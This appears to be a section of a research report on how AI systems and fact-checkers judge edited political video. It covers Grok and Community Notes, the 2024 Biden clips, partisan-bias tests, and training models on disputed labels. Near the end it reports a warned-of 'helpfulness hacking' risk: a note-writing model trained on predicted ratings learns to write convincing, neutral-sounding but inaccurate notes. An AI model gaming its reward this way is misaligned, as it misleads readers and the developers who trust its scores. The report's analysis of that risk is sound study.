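Comparing rulings on the same posts would be more informative, but few posts get more than one. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 15.6% had at least one note and 3.3% displayed one. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found even less overlap in spring 2025. Only 4.9% of the posts that users asked Grok about had received a note, or 9.98% when the user wanted something verified. Grok usually replied within minutes, while a displayed note typically came hours later. But half of Grok's replies got 44 views or fewer,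 so a displayed note may reach many more people.

When Grok and Community Notes assess the same post, they usually agree. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok called false and 1.6% of those it called true. Those rates imply that Grok had called the post true in about a fifth of the cases where X displayed a note. In 37.4% of those cases, the note concerned framing, context, outdated information or minor details and did not dispute the post's main claim, so Grok and the note could both be right.

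### What carries over to footage

Few of these rulings were about footage. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, even though that category included real footage in a false context. Allen, Resnick and their colleagues used news articles, and *NewsBench* used written claims.

For real footage, the evidence on Grok is mostly individual errors, which don't establish how often it gets things wrong. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok while old war footage circulated alongside AI-generated strikes. In September 2025, X users shared CCTV footage with a false story about a Bangladeshi man. When asked for details, Grok said it showed a fatal beating in Mumbai in October 2024. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found every detail wrong. That's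 Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* describes the opposite mistake, in which people relied on Grok to claim that genuine 2025 protest footage on the American channel MSNBC dated from 2017.

None of the agreement studies had several fact-checkers independently judge the same edited clips, so a kappa of 0.38 for articles can't be used to estimate agreement on footage. Agreement on clips could be higher, because a full recording can settle what someone said and when, or lower, because judges may infer different claims from the same clip.

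Other findings are more likely to carry over to footage. Its judges will probably also agree less on borderline cases than on obvious ones, since they have to draw the same kinds of boundaries as judges of articles. Searching for evidence will probably help at least as much as it does with articles, because a clip rarely shows what its editor removed.

### Facts, implied claims and categories

Judges rating an edited clip can disagree about the facts, what the clip implies, or what to call it. A low kappa doesn't show which kind of disagreement occurred, and each kind needs a different remedy.

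| Disagreement over | Example from the studies | Example with the *Panorama* clip | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Snopes and PolitiFact rated the DMX claim three days apart | One judge places the call for a peaceful march just after the line about fighting, another almost 54 minutes before it | The full record, and a date on each ruling |
| The implied claim | Snopes and PolitiFact interpreted "anyone" differently in Carson's column | One judge thinks the clip says what Trump told the crowd, another that it sums up the effect of his speech | Writing the claim down first, and asking viewers what they concluded |
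| The category | Experts disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard for "false" | One judge chooses Altered, another Missing Context | Clearer definitions, with borderline examples |

More evidence will settle many disputes over facts, but it can't settle where the threshold for "misleading" should be. Clearer definitions can help judges apply categories more consistently, though people may still object to the threshold. Disputes over what a clip implies are partly factual, because researchers can show the clip to viewers and ask what they think happened.

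Researchers could measure these disagreements separately by having each judge record the cuts and their times, the implied claim and the final label. Crowd workers in Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) similarly rated written statements on seven aspects of truthfulness, and the separate ratings made their judgements easier to interpret than a single score.

If two fact-checkers agreed on how a video was cut and what claim the edit implied, but one labeled it Altered and the other Missing Context, a study that compared only their labels would record a complete disagreement. A model that agreed with both about the cuts and the claim, and chose one of those two labels, would be marked right or wrong depending on whose label the researchers used.

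## Accusations of partisan labelling and how to test them

Disagreement among judges becomes a political problem when one side believes the judges favour the other. This happened in the United States in June 2024 over several clips of President Joe Biden, who was then 81 and seeking re-election. Democrats called the clips fakes, while Republicans called them proof that he was failing. A televised debate late that month changed many people's opinion of the fact-checks.

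### Normandy, Italy and Los Angeles

The first clips came from a D-Day anniversary ceremony in Normandy on 6 June. In one 13-second clip, Biden turns away from the French president, bends as if to sit, and stops halfway because nobody else is sitting. RNC Research, an X account run by the Republican National Committee (RNC) and Donald Trump's campaign, captioned it "Awkward". Other users said that Biden was reaching for a chair that didn't exist, or that he had soiled himself. *Fact-checking viral claims about Joe Biden at D-Day anniversary event* (Gyamfi Asiedu and Swann, 2024) points out that the chairs are visible behind him in the clip. In the full video, everyone on stage sits down seconds after the clip ends.

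A second Normandy clip shows Biden and his wife walking off while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, greets veterans. The activist Charlie Kirk wrote that Biden had left Macron to honour the veterans alone. The full video shows that Biden shook hands with five veterans on stage before he left, and that Macron left about two minutes later.

A week later, at the G7 summit in Italy, the leaders watched a parachute display. A short clip seemed to show Biden drifting away from the group until the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, fetched him for a photograph. Cercone (2024), in *Video at G7 shows Biden talking to skydivers, not wandering off*, found that longer footage and video from another angle showed parachutists on the grass beside him. Biden had turned to speak to them and give a thumbs up.

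The New York Post also narrowed the frame, cutting out a man kneeling to pack a parachute, and ran the front-page headline "Meander in Chief". News reports disagree about whether the earlier version from RNC Research was cropped. Williams and Waldenberg, in *Right-wing media outlets use deceptively cropped video*, call it uncropped, while ABC News' *Seeing is believing?* (2024), an Associated Press story, calls it cropped. According to Cercone, it was a shortened clip that still showed a skydiver whom the Post cut out. A community note on the Post's version said only "The video has been cropped", so readers did not learn from it that Biden had been greeting someone.

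The Los Angeles clip is the hardest of the four to judge. On 15 June Biden left the stage of a fundraiser with former president Barack Obama, and posts said he froze and Obama had to lead him away. The Associated Press article *Biden's pause as he left a star-studded LA fundraiser becomes a target* describes longer footage that Biden's campaign gave the agency. Biden waves, points and claps, then stands still for about seven seconds looking at the crowd. He starts moving when Obama takes his arm and puts a hand on his back.

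The longer recordings disprove what people said about the Normandy and G7 clips. The longer Los Angeles recording adds the applause and the waving, but it also confirms the pause and Obama's hand on Biden's arm. The footage doesn't show why Biden stopped, which remains in dispute. A White House spokesman said he was taking in the applause, while a spokesman for the host, Jimmy Kimmel, said he was trying to hear people shouting from the front rows. Both explanations could be true, but they came from people on Biden's side of the event. A careful ruling would have described the seven-second pause and Obama's hand on Biden's arm, and left the cause open because the video couldn't establish it.

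### How both campaigns used "cheap fake"

On 17 June a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a "rash of videos" edited to make Biden look frail or confused. She called them "cheap fakes", a term she credited to the press, and said they were "done in bad faith" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2024). Later in the same answer she mistakenly called them "deep fakes".

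Her examples in that answer were Normandy and Italy, where the longer footage supported her. But the question was about the videos as a group, and news reports also quoted her reply in stories about the Los Angeles clip. The term fitted some of the clips but was also applied to that one, which it fitted badly.

The Trump campaign responded with a meme that defined a cheap fake as "any unedited video of Joe Biden's ..." that his administration wanted to keep from the public. Karoline Leavitt, a campaign spokeswoman, said in the Washington Examiner's *Biden camp hunts for viral Trump missteps while bashing GOP 'cheap fakes'* that her team was "simply posting real videos". Steven Cheung, the campaign's communications director, dismissed the Biden team's complaints in AFP's *'Cheapfakes'* as a "ridiculous" response to "cold, hard reality". The footage was real, but someone had cut off the chair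 clip seconds before Biden sat down. The campaign's definition also assumed that Biden was in decline, which is what the clips were supposed to prove.

The White House wanted to do more than correct individual clips. A senior official told the Examiner that good defence could turn into offence if it made people think "I should be skeptical" the next time they saw such a video. General warnings like this also lower trust in clips that don't mislead.

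On 20 June Biden's campaign posted a 2-minute-24-second montage that it said showed Trump "getting confused, lost, wandering off, and waving to nobody". Trump's campaign in turn called the montage a cheap fake. Swann (2024), writing for PolitiFact, noted that the campaign cited no specific evidence and that the clips kept their original sound, with no voiceover or subtitles. The Associated Press story, however, described the montage as out of context.

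Original sound doesn't rule out a misleading trim, since the chair clip also had its original sound. Someone would have to compare each moment in the montage with a longer recording to settle the matter, and the answer could differ between moments. Some misleading material certainly did target Trump that month. Social media users shared an image of him holding his son's hand at a Florida rally as proof that he needed help leaving the stage, but the original video shows the two briefly clasping hands in greeting and Trump walking off unaided.

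### What the debate changed

Biden debated Trump on 27 June and repeatedly lost his train of thought. That night Chuck Todd of NBC, quoted by Fox News, said that Biden looked like the caricature conservative media had been painting, "and there were no clips tonight". The actor George Clooney had been a host of the Los Angeles fundraiser. He wrote on 10 July that the Biden he met there was "the same man we all witnessed at the debate", according to Axios' *George Clooney shares “devastating” feedback on Biden* (2024). Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July.

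Critics of the fact-checkers felt vindicated after the debate. William Jacobson, a law professor at Cornell, had told Fox News before it that the fact-checkers were "running cover for the Biden campaign". National Review's *Remember When Biden Was Perfectly Fine at the Hollywood Fundraiser?* (2024) revisited the AP article that answered the claim that Biden froze and Obama led him away. The AP had said that Biden "paused amid cheers and applause", but the magazine said the claim described what had "quite obviously" happened. Harsanyi (2024), in *How Biden’s Mental Decline Went From ‘Misinformation’ to Fact in a Week*, complained that journalists had called the videos misinformation days before they accepted what the videos seemed to show.

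The critics' argument can hold even if every fact-check was right. A reader who saw one article after another about deceptive Biden videos could reasonably conclude that the worry about his age was invented. The AP article encouraged this by describing the Los Angeles clip as one of a series, "some of them edited", used to suggest he was unfit. It also relied heavily on Biden's staff, who had an obvious interest in the answer, to explain the pause. According to *Now It Can Be Told*, a report in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Jean-Pierre later testified to House investigators that "cheap fakes" was a prepared talking point, though she couldn't remember who wrote it.

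Glenn Kessler, who had checked the G7 video for The Washington Post, defended his work to the Columbia Journalism Review. He argued that a fact-check shouldn't call a video manipulated and then add that it contains a larger truth about Biden being old, because the newspaper's political reporters covered Biden's age separately. Lucas Graves, who studies fact-checking at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that fact-checking works best on narrow claims, but he called the resulting neglect of the whole picture the industry's "Achilles' heel".

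Kessler is right about the G7 clip. The crop misled viewers by leaving out the parachutists on the grass, and Biden's debate performance two weeks later doesn't change that. A true belief about his health doesn't make the crop fair, just as Price's real wealth didn't excuse ABC's edit of his sermon. But Kessler's defence doesn't help with Los Angeles, where the main facts in the posts matched the longer video and only the explanation was open to dispute. Viewers could also disagree about Biden's attention without being misled. CJR quoted Keren Landman, a doctor and reporter at Vox, who thought it seemed off in the edited G7 footage and that the unedited version might show this too.

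Investigators have not settled whether Biden was fit to serve throughout his presidency. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), written by the Republican majority's staff, says that aides hid his decline. House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied with testimony from two of his chiefs of staff that he was fit throughout. An AI system asked about the G7 clip can answer without taking a side in this dispute. It can say that Biden had turned to greet parachutists, and that this one moment is poor evidence about his health either way.

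### Meta drops its US fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers to rate posts in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in a post titled *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these had shown in what some fact-checkers chose to check and how. He said that too much of what they rated was legitimate political debate, and that Meta's system then put intrusive labels on those posts and cut their reach. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in a video that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created.

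Kaplan's strongest point is about selection. A fact-checker can rate every post correctly and still favour one party by mostly checking the other, and reviewing the individual ratings would not reveal this. The complaint about penalties is weaker because Meta designed them. Kaplan also gave no figures in his post on how the ratings were divided between the parties.

Meta replaced the programme with notes modelled on X's, which need support from opposing camps. It launched them in April 2025, according to ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox*. If Republicans' posts drew more labels because the professionals were biased, the gap should shrink or vanish under such a system.

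### Which party's posts receive notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tested that prediction on X using 218,382 English-language notes that contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed. When two versions of that method disagreed or one was missing, they applied an AI model to the poster's recent tweets.

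| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

Republicans' posts therefore received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The ratio fell to 1.7 with only one of the two methods for guessing party, and to 2.1 with only the other. The gap was widest for health, where 81.9% of helpful notes were on Republicans' posts, and narrowest for the economy, where 63.7% were.

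Renault and colleagues found evidence against two innocent explanations for why Republicans' posts get more notes. Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 tweets containing the word "the", which counts against the explanation that Republicans post more. Notes on Republicans' posts also succeeded more often, with odds about 63% higher after the researchers allowed for the topic and for the poster's followers, verification and number of tweets. If most contributors were Democrats targeting Republicans, many of those notes should have failed, because raters on the other side would have rejected them.

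This is good evidence that professional fact-checkers' politics didn't create the whole gap. It doesn't show that those fact-checkers were fair, since they could have added their own bias to a real difference. The baseline, a sample of tweets containing "the", is also too broad because it includes posts about topics like football and dinner. The relevant comparison is with posts that make checkable claims and reach enough people for somebody to write a note.

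Counting helpful notes also misses some misleading posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that requiring raters to agree leaves divisive posts without notes, so the count will be too low for whichever party's misleading posts divide raters more. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on left-leaning authors' posts were more likely to disappear after X had shown them. This could make the Democrats' share look smaller than it was at first, depending on when researchers record a note's status.

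Who picks the posts also matters. Chuai and colleagues cite a study of an X feature that lets ordinary users request a note. It found that users disproportionately requested notes on Democrats' posts, while contributors more often wrote notes on Republicans' posts. Chuai and colleagues also cite a finding that PolitiFact rated Republicans' statements false about three times as often as Democrats'. They conclude that nobody yet knows how much of such gaps comes from selection and how much from real differences in what people post.

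### Unequal suspensions under neutral rules

Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues had studied a heavier penalty, account suspension, the year before in a *Nature* paper described in MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election, half using the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

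The researchers then looked at the news sites that these users had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and so did groups of ordinary people with equal numbers from each party. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A rule that penalised such links without regard to politics would therefore have affected more Trump supporters. Data from 16 countries, collected between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news.

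Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected readers to object that the result depends on who defines misinformation. The balanced panels partly address this objection, because Republicans helped choose the low-rated sites. But a site's reputation is only a rough guide to any one link, since unreliable outlets publish some true stories and good ones make mistakes. It is even less reliable for video, as the New York Post and the BBC, both established news organisations, each published a misleading edit.

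The suspensions are also hard to interpret. The nine months included the attack on the Capitol, after which Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, so it may have suspended many of these users for something other than bad links. The analysis shows that unequal suspensions can't prove bias, and Rand said that this would be equally true if liberals had been suspended more. As MIT Sloan notes, the analysis does not rule out bias by the platforms.

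### Three causes of the same gap

Suppose one judge rules on 1,000 clips from Party A, of which 200 mislead, and 1,000 from Party B, of which 100 do. The judge catches 80% of the misleading clips and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones, whichever party they come from.

Party A: (0.80 × 200) + (0.05 × 800) = 160 + 40 = 200 flags

Party B: (0.80 × 100) + (0.05 × 900) = 80 + 45 = 125 flags

Each party could publish a true statistic that makes the judge look biased against it. Party A gets 60% more flags than Party B under identical standards (200 versus 125). But 45 of Party B's flags (36%) are wrong, compared with 40 of Party A's (20%).

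The same totals can also arise when the judge is given an unfair selection of clips. Suppose each party posts 10,000 clips and exactly 1,000 of them mislead, so neither party is worse. The judge is given 1,000 clips from each party, but users report Party A's misleading clips more often, so Party A's selection includes 200 misleading clips and Party B's only 100. The judge again flags 200 and 125. The outcome is unfair to Party A even though the judge treated every clip equally.

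A third possible cause of the gap is bias in the reference labels, the answers developers use to train and score a model. In this example, each party's 1,000 clips include 100 that are misleading and 100 that are fair but borderline. Labellers mark the borderline clips as misleading when they come from Party A and as fair when they come from Party B. A model that learns this bias flags 80% of the 200 Party A clips labelled misleading, and 5% of the other 800.

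| Cause of the gap | Misleading clips that the judge sees (A, B) | Fair clips wrongly flagged (A, B) | Total flags (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A posts more misleading clips | 200, 100 | 40 of 800, 45 of 900 | 200, 125 |
| Users report Party A's misleading clips more | 200, 100 | 40 of 800, 45 of 900 | 200, 125 |
| Labels are harsher on Party A's borderline clips | 100, 100 | 120 of 900, 45 of 900 | 200, 125 |

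With biased labels, the model wrongly flags 13.3% of Party A's fair clips and 5% of Party B's. But a developer who scored the model against the same labels would report that it was even-handed, because it would appear to catch 80% of misleading clips and wrongly flag 5% of fair ones for both parties.

Each cause needs its own check. To measure what the parties actually post, researchers have to sample clips at random from everything posted, rather than from what users report or fact-checkers choose. To test the labels, they can ask people from both parties to relabel the clips, ideally from transcripts with the names removed, since viewers would recognise Trump or Biden on video. To test the judge itself, they can give it matched pairs of clips that differ only in whom they help or harm.

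The studies of X and Twitter address bias in the labels better than bias in selection, because both used judgements from people across the political divide. The table can't be filled in for June 2024, because no study drew a random sample of that month's campaign clips. Fact-checkers wrote more about clips of Biden than of Trump, which could reflect what was circulating, what they chose to look at, or both.

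### What studies of model slant measure

People who accuse AI judges of bias usually point to the political leanings of language models. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans assess how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents thought that nearly all the leading models leaned left, and Democrats tended to agree. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

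That measures how people perceive answers to policy questions, which matters to the companies selling the models. It is only indirect evidence of how models judge clips, because a model whose answers favour higher taxes could still report accurately where an editor cut a speech. The leanings themselves can also be unstable. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a well-known political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely than when they had to pick a listed option.

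Two other studies come closer to the task. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score the answers of other models, on collections of true and false statements. The data was meant to teach only truthfulness, but the reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Some of this bias could come from slanted examples in the data and some from associations the models had learned earlier. Either way, developers can't assume that a model trained to be truthful will be politically neutral.

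Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models rate their agreement with short texts on contested subjects. The models mostly gave similar ratings when the texts came with no information about the author. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, agreement dropped, even in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An AI system that judges clips runs a similar risk, because the poster's name and party often come with the video.

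Raters on the left and the right both preferred Li and Bakker's AI-written notes to human ones on average, which is some evidence that the notes didn't plainly favour a party. But those notes covered all kinds of posts, and approval from both sides doesn't show that the AI writer chose its posts evenly. None of these studies tested rulings on edited political footage.

The dispute over Biden's clips could also affect models directly. Articles from June 2024 often group all the clips together as cheap fakes. A model trained on them, or a chatbot that finds them in a search, may repeat the label for the Los Angeles clip even though the longer video confirmed the pause. Articles from July could instead lead it to treat the G7 clip as an early sign of decline that the press had covered up. The longer footage is the safest source for either clip.

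### The US order on ideological neutrality

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

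The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the company must pay to shut the system down. Companies can show compliance by disclosing information such as a model's system prompt, specifications and evaluations, and the order directs the government to avoid demanding sensitive technical details where it can. It doesn't regulate how X or Meta labels posts, or what a chatbot tells the public. A company that sells one model to everyone may still adjust it for all its customers to keep the government's business.

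For a disputed clip, most of the truth-seeking principle is sound advice. A model that followed it would report the parachutists at the G7 and acknowledge uncertainty about why Biden paused in Los Angeles. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because the order contains no test for neutrality and no threshold for unacceptable slant. An official who compared flag totals could mistake the 200 and 125 in the worked example for proof of partisanship, even though the judge had treated both parties alike. Because the ban covers what developers do intentionally, bias that a model picked up from the labels without anyone intending it might not violate the ban.

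Critics of the order object that it lets the government of the day decide which views count as ideology. This is a real risk for political footage, because the White House is often involved in the dispute. In June 2024 the Biden White House called damaging clips of the president "cheap fakes", and the Trump White House calls the *Panorama* edit "doctored" and "bogus". A company that wants to keep a federal contract would have a reason to adopt the administration's word for a clip, whichever party held office.

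## Training models to make these judgements

A model that learns from people's rulings can pick up their mistakes and political leanings along with their skill. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing examples carefully and recording more than a verdict for each one. Researchers have mostly trained models on written text, captioned photographs and forged media. They have done very little training on comparing an edited speech with its full recording.

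### What a training example should hold

If a clip is labelled only "misleading", a model can't learn from the label what misled people. It could learn to associate the label with the cut, the caption or the politician on screen. A fuller example would add the five other items in the table, which uses the Los Angeles clip of Joe Biden. The footage is real, but the ten judgements are invented.

| Part of the example | Los Angeles clip |
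|---|---|
| Clip | Biden stands still on stage until Barack Obama takes his arm. The post says that he froze and Obama had to lead him away. |
| Full record | Longer footage of the fundraiser on 15 June 2024, which Biden's campaign gave to the Associated Press |
| Implied claim | Biden stopped because he was confused, and couldn't leave the stage without help. |
| Difference | The longer footage adds applause, and Biden waving, pointing and clapping. It also confirms the pause and Obama's hand on his arm. |
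| Ruling | "Biden waved to the crowd, stood still for about seven seconds, and moved when Obama took his arm. The footage doesn't show why he stopped." |
| Human judgements | Misleading: 5. Not misleading: 4. Can't tell: 1. |

People who disagree about the label could still accept this ruling.

Developers should store each labeller's judgement separately, along with the reason for it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict how people disagree about short texts. In two of its four datasets the labellers had explained their answers, and the explanations consistently helped the systems that used them.

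The clip itself should come with its sound or a transcript, and enough frames to follow the story. Luo and colleagues found that 93.4% of the news videos they examined posed at least one problem for choosing frames. In one video, the opening and closing shots of an accident looked alike, but only the closing shots showed the rescue.

### Where the examples come from

Published fact-checks are the quickest source of training examples, because fact-checkers have already found the original footage and explained what was wrong. But they mostly choose claims that look false, so training data drawn from their work includes few clips that aren't misleading.

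*A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem. Its dataset, GroundLie360, comes from Snopes articles and has 995 real videos and 1,049 fake ones. Labellers marked the misleading part of each fake, such as a false phrase in the title or the moment of a deceptive cut. The dataset also includes 588 supporting videos, some of them the originals. However, when two labellers disagreed about a video's label, an expert chose the final one, so that label doesn't show the disagreement.

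Balancing the totals doesn't ensure that the dataset contains enough benign edits, because a video can count as real if its claim is true, whether or not anyone cut it. When Yang and colleagues prompted existing models to sort the fakes by type, only about 6% of the videos flagged for a deceptive cut or reordering had one. The system also scored an F1 of only 2.4 out of 100 at finding the exact cut. The researchers suggest that it had too little information to tell misleading edits from normal ones. It saw only 16 frames at a time and used small models, so a current model might do better.

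Developers can also make misleading edits from recordings they already have, so that they know exactly what was removed or moved, as with the test videos in EVID-Bench. But a model trained on these examples may learn the habits of whoever made them. Prasad and Chakravarthi report that HAMMER, an earlier detector, was 93% accurate on a dataset of news photographs and captions with local tampering, but 19% accurate on an extension with captions that changed the whole story. Their own model, trained on the extension, reached 96% on other examples from it.

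A model needs examples of benign edits, although they are the hardest to find. Suppose a training set has 1,000 clips with cuts, of which 900 mislead. A model that flags every cut will be right 90% of the time. If only 50 of the next 1,000 clips with cuts are misleading, the same rule will be right 5% of the time and wrongly flag 950 fair clips.

One remedy that has so far only been proposed is to train models on matched fair and misleading versions of the same footage, which EVID-Bench lacks. The misleading version of the minister's speech would drop "if the council can pay for it", and the fair version would drop a repeated phrase of similar length. Editors would have to vary where they cut, because if every fair cut fell in a pause and every misleading one fell mid-sentence, the model could learn to classify edits by whether they fall in a pause. Viewers should also check that the fair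 versions don't mislead.

### Learning from a split vote

Most training sets keep only the majority's label. The five-to-four split over the Los Angeles clip would become "misleading", exactly like a clip on which all ten people agreed. A model can instead learn to predict the share of people who would choose each label. A common way to score such a prediction is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ pₖ × ln(qₖ)

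Here pₖ is the share of people who chose label *k*, qₖ is the share the model predicted, and the sum runs over all the labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. In the example, the shares of people were 0.5 for "misleading", 0.4 for "not misleading" and 0.1 for "can't tell".

| Model's prediction | Loss if the target is the majority label | Loss if the target is the full split | Manhattan distance from the full split |
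|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0 |

For the confident model in the top row, the loss against the full split is −(0.5 × ln 0.90 + 0.4 × ln 0.05 + 0.1 × ln 0.05) = 1.55. Training on the majority label favours this model, whose predictions badly understate the disagreement, while training on the full split favours the other model, which predicted the split perfectly.

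Even that perfect prediction has a loss of 0.94, so cross-entropy is awkward for comparing results between clips. The LeWiDi contest replaced it with Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. For ordered labels it used Wasserstein distance, which penalises a prediction more the further it is from people's answers. This would suit fact-checkers' scales, where mistaking "false" for "mostly false" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "true".

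A split among ten labellers is only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split, and some of the disagreement may come from carelessness. Developers should use the full record to correct labellers' factual mistakes before storing their judgements.

Reasoning models may need extra training to predict how people's judgements will split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with one right answer, with similar models trained on human preferences. The tasks were judging hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. On the most disputed items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample, where people mostly agreed, they came closer in 62%. Making them reason for longer didn't significantly help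 on the disputed items.

### Jury learning and its successors

Predicting how many people will take each side doesn't reveal who they are. Two clips could each divide ten people equally, one along party lines and the other within both parties. Cross-entropy would not distinguish between these splits, but a platform might reasonably handle the clips differently.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem for toxic comments. Its model learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

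On average, the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on the rating scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they included more people from minority groups than the dataset did, which changed 14% of the decisions.

Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible, but that choice can still be unfair. A jury with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats seems sensible for the Biden clips, but it would leave out independents, and a company could quietly pick a friendlier jury. The method's search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its ruling may be more useful. If replacing one Democrat with a Republican would be enough, the system could describe the footage and leave off the label. Gordon and colleagues didn't test the method on video.

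Later systems predict each person's labels from examples of their past ones. Sorensen and Choi's *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) won the contest by giving a language model as many of a person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) came second with a similar method. The top three teams all predicted each person's label and then combined the predictions to estimate the overall split of labels.

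The gains were sometimes small. On a set of possibly ironic posts, the winner predicted individual labels with an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that rule. The contest also used only text. Every labeller in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results didn't show whether a model could predict the views of people who weren't in its training data.

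Some developers would rather replace the human jury with several AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues that models make many of the same mistakes, so a large panel provides far fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks the AI judges likely to be most reliable for each item. It agreed with human experts more than a single judge or a fixed panel did, but it still needed human labels to learn which judges to trust.

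### Rewarding notes that raters like

Community Notes supplies many more human judgements. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed using these judgements for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn the highest reward.

Human raters couldn't assess every draft note a model writes in training, so the proposal has a second model predict how people with different viewpoints would rate each one. The system uses these predicted ratings to estimate the note's helpfulness score, which is high only if people who usually disagree with each other like the note. The first model is trained with that score as its reward. The proposal didn't include a training run, so it provided no evidence that the method works.

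X has since tried something related. Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok, a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data to learn what people had found helpful. X also customised one of the models that reject weak drafts. X hasn't specified the training algorithm, so we don't know whether it is the one in the proposal. Miller and colleagues compare the whole note-writing system with other writers, rather than CN Grok with ordinary Grok, so their results don't show how much the extra training helped.

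Their system also learns from ratings without retraining. One component compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent successful notes and 100 recent failures, and rejects drafts that repeat a specific mistake. When X introduced Collaborative Notes, the company's Keith Coleman described "continuous learning from community feedback" as another benefit, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

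The proposal warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound convincing and neutral but aren't accurate. It also says that a model that only maximises the score will probably settle on bland notes, and suggests rewarding originality as well. A note bland enough to please both sides could fail to correct the false impression left by edited footage, for example by saying only that the BBC had shortened Trump's speech.

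Human ratings can favour accurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite research by Matthew Allen's team, which found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But this doesn't show that ratings would remain a good guide once a model was trained to maximise them.

Li and Bakker give some reason for doubt, although their AI writer was prompted, not trained on ratings. Raters preferred its notes to human ones, praised their sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But raters who found fault with a note tagged it "incorrect" about as often when AI wrote it (24.0%) as when a human did (22.6%). Raters seem to have liked the AI notes more, but those who criticized them don't seem to have found them more accurate.

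A model may also predict ratings accurately without identifying what raters are responding to. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) found that models could predict fairly well whether people would find a note helpful but were poor at identifying the reasons. Giving the models clearer definitions of each reason greatly improved their answers. A reward based on separate predictions for accuracy, sources and tone would at least show developers which one most affected the score.

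The success of AI note writers could make the training data worse. AI now writes about half of the notes that X displays, so a model trained on recent notes would partly be copying earlier models. It would also have no ratings for clips that those models passed over and no person noticed.

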